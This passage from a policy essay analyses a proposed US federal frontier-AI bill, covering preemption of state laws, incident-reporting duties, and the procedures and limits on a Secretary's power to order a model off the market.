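The states' defenders argue that Congress acts too slowly. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter on 16 June against the June draft's three-year freeze. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, who called three years "a lifetime in AI". His frontier bill had passed a Utah House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House opposed it. There was no national law to replace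 Utah's rules at the time, which weakens the claim that the choice is between state rules and national ones. Even so, Fiefia thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is most of what the FRONTIER Act covers.

Opinion on federal preemption doesn't divide neatly by party. The conservative Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had criticized the draft in June, endorsed the July bill after its sponsors narrowed the preemption, as Capitol Releases notes. The endorsement suggests that critics care about the scope of preemption as well as the principle.

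The July text has two flaws that even supporters of a ceiling should want to fix. First, its preemption clause would take effect on enactment, but the federal duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor would begin a year later. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its framework rules a year before federal ones replaced them. The Institute for Security + Technology had warned of such a gap in its critique of OpenAI's blueprint. Second, *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a court might strike down the federal disclosure duties but leave the preemption standing. A single sentence could fix both flaws by preempting a state rule only while an equivalent federal duty is in force.

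With a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state required reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that injured someone, while federal law allowed 72 hours and covered every loss of control. Each law is stricter in one respect. Congress could avoid much litigation by having courts compare individual duties instead of whole statutes. A company would then report injuries within 24 hours and other losses of control within 72. On the same panel as Schruers, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress instead match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts.

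States should probably be able to require additional reports but not to block releases. An extra state report costs a developer a few million dollars. But developers release the same models everywhere, so a state that could delay a release might delay it for the whole country, at a cost of $2 billion a month in the example. Federal law could set minimum requirements for disclosure, audits and incident reports, and give only the federal government the power to halt a model. States could then add protections without each gaining control over the national market.

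### Limits on the regulator

Rules on how officials may use the power to stop a model matter more as that power grows. The order that took Fable 5 off the market in June came without published criteria or a hearing. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure would prevent some of this.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. At the hearing, the government would have to show its evidence and prove that the order was justified. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons, and would last 90 days unless the Secretary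 made a new finding.

The Secretary would also have to state the conditions for ending the order and lift it once they were met. Anthropic had no such list of conditions in June. Congress would receive every order within three days, and the public could read the final orders, with some redactions.

The bill is weakest on the criteria for issuing an order. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has already published relevant methods, and the bill doesn't require it to publish any. A secretary who wanted more discretion could avoid the assessment by publishing nothing. Congress could instead set a deadline for publishing the tests and danger levels that would normally justify an order, with exceptions for new threats. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish which abilities they were testing for and how they judged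 the results.

Courts also could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so an order as short as the one against Fable 5 could still end before any judge examined the evidence. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer. Forty-five days without the model would cost the same $3 billion as the review at the start. Letting a court hear an urgent appeal within about a week, while the order stayed in force, would add little danger.

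The bill tries to stop officials from evading these limits by making its emergency procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter to Anthropic relied on export controls and the danger of foreign military use. A future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the bill's limits didn't apply. To prevent that, Congress would have to apply the limits to any order that takes a frontier model off the domestic market on security grounds, whatever law officials cite.

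These protections all help developers facing too much intervention, but almost nothing in the bill protects the public from too little. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could ignore the warning without explanation. The Under Secretary, who would know the subject best, would have only an advisory role and would owe the job to the Secretary. If the Secretary had to answer each warning in writing within a few days, with a copy to Congress, it would be clear who had decided to let a model run and why, though the Secretary could still choose not to stop it.
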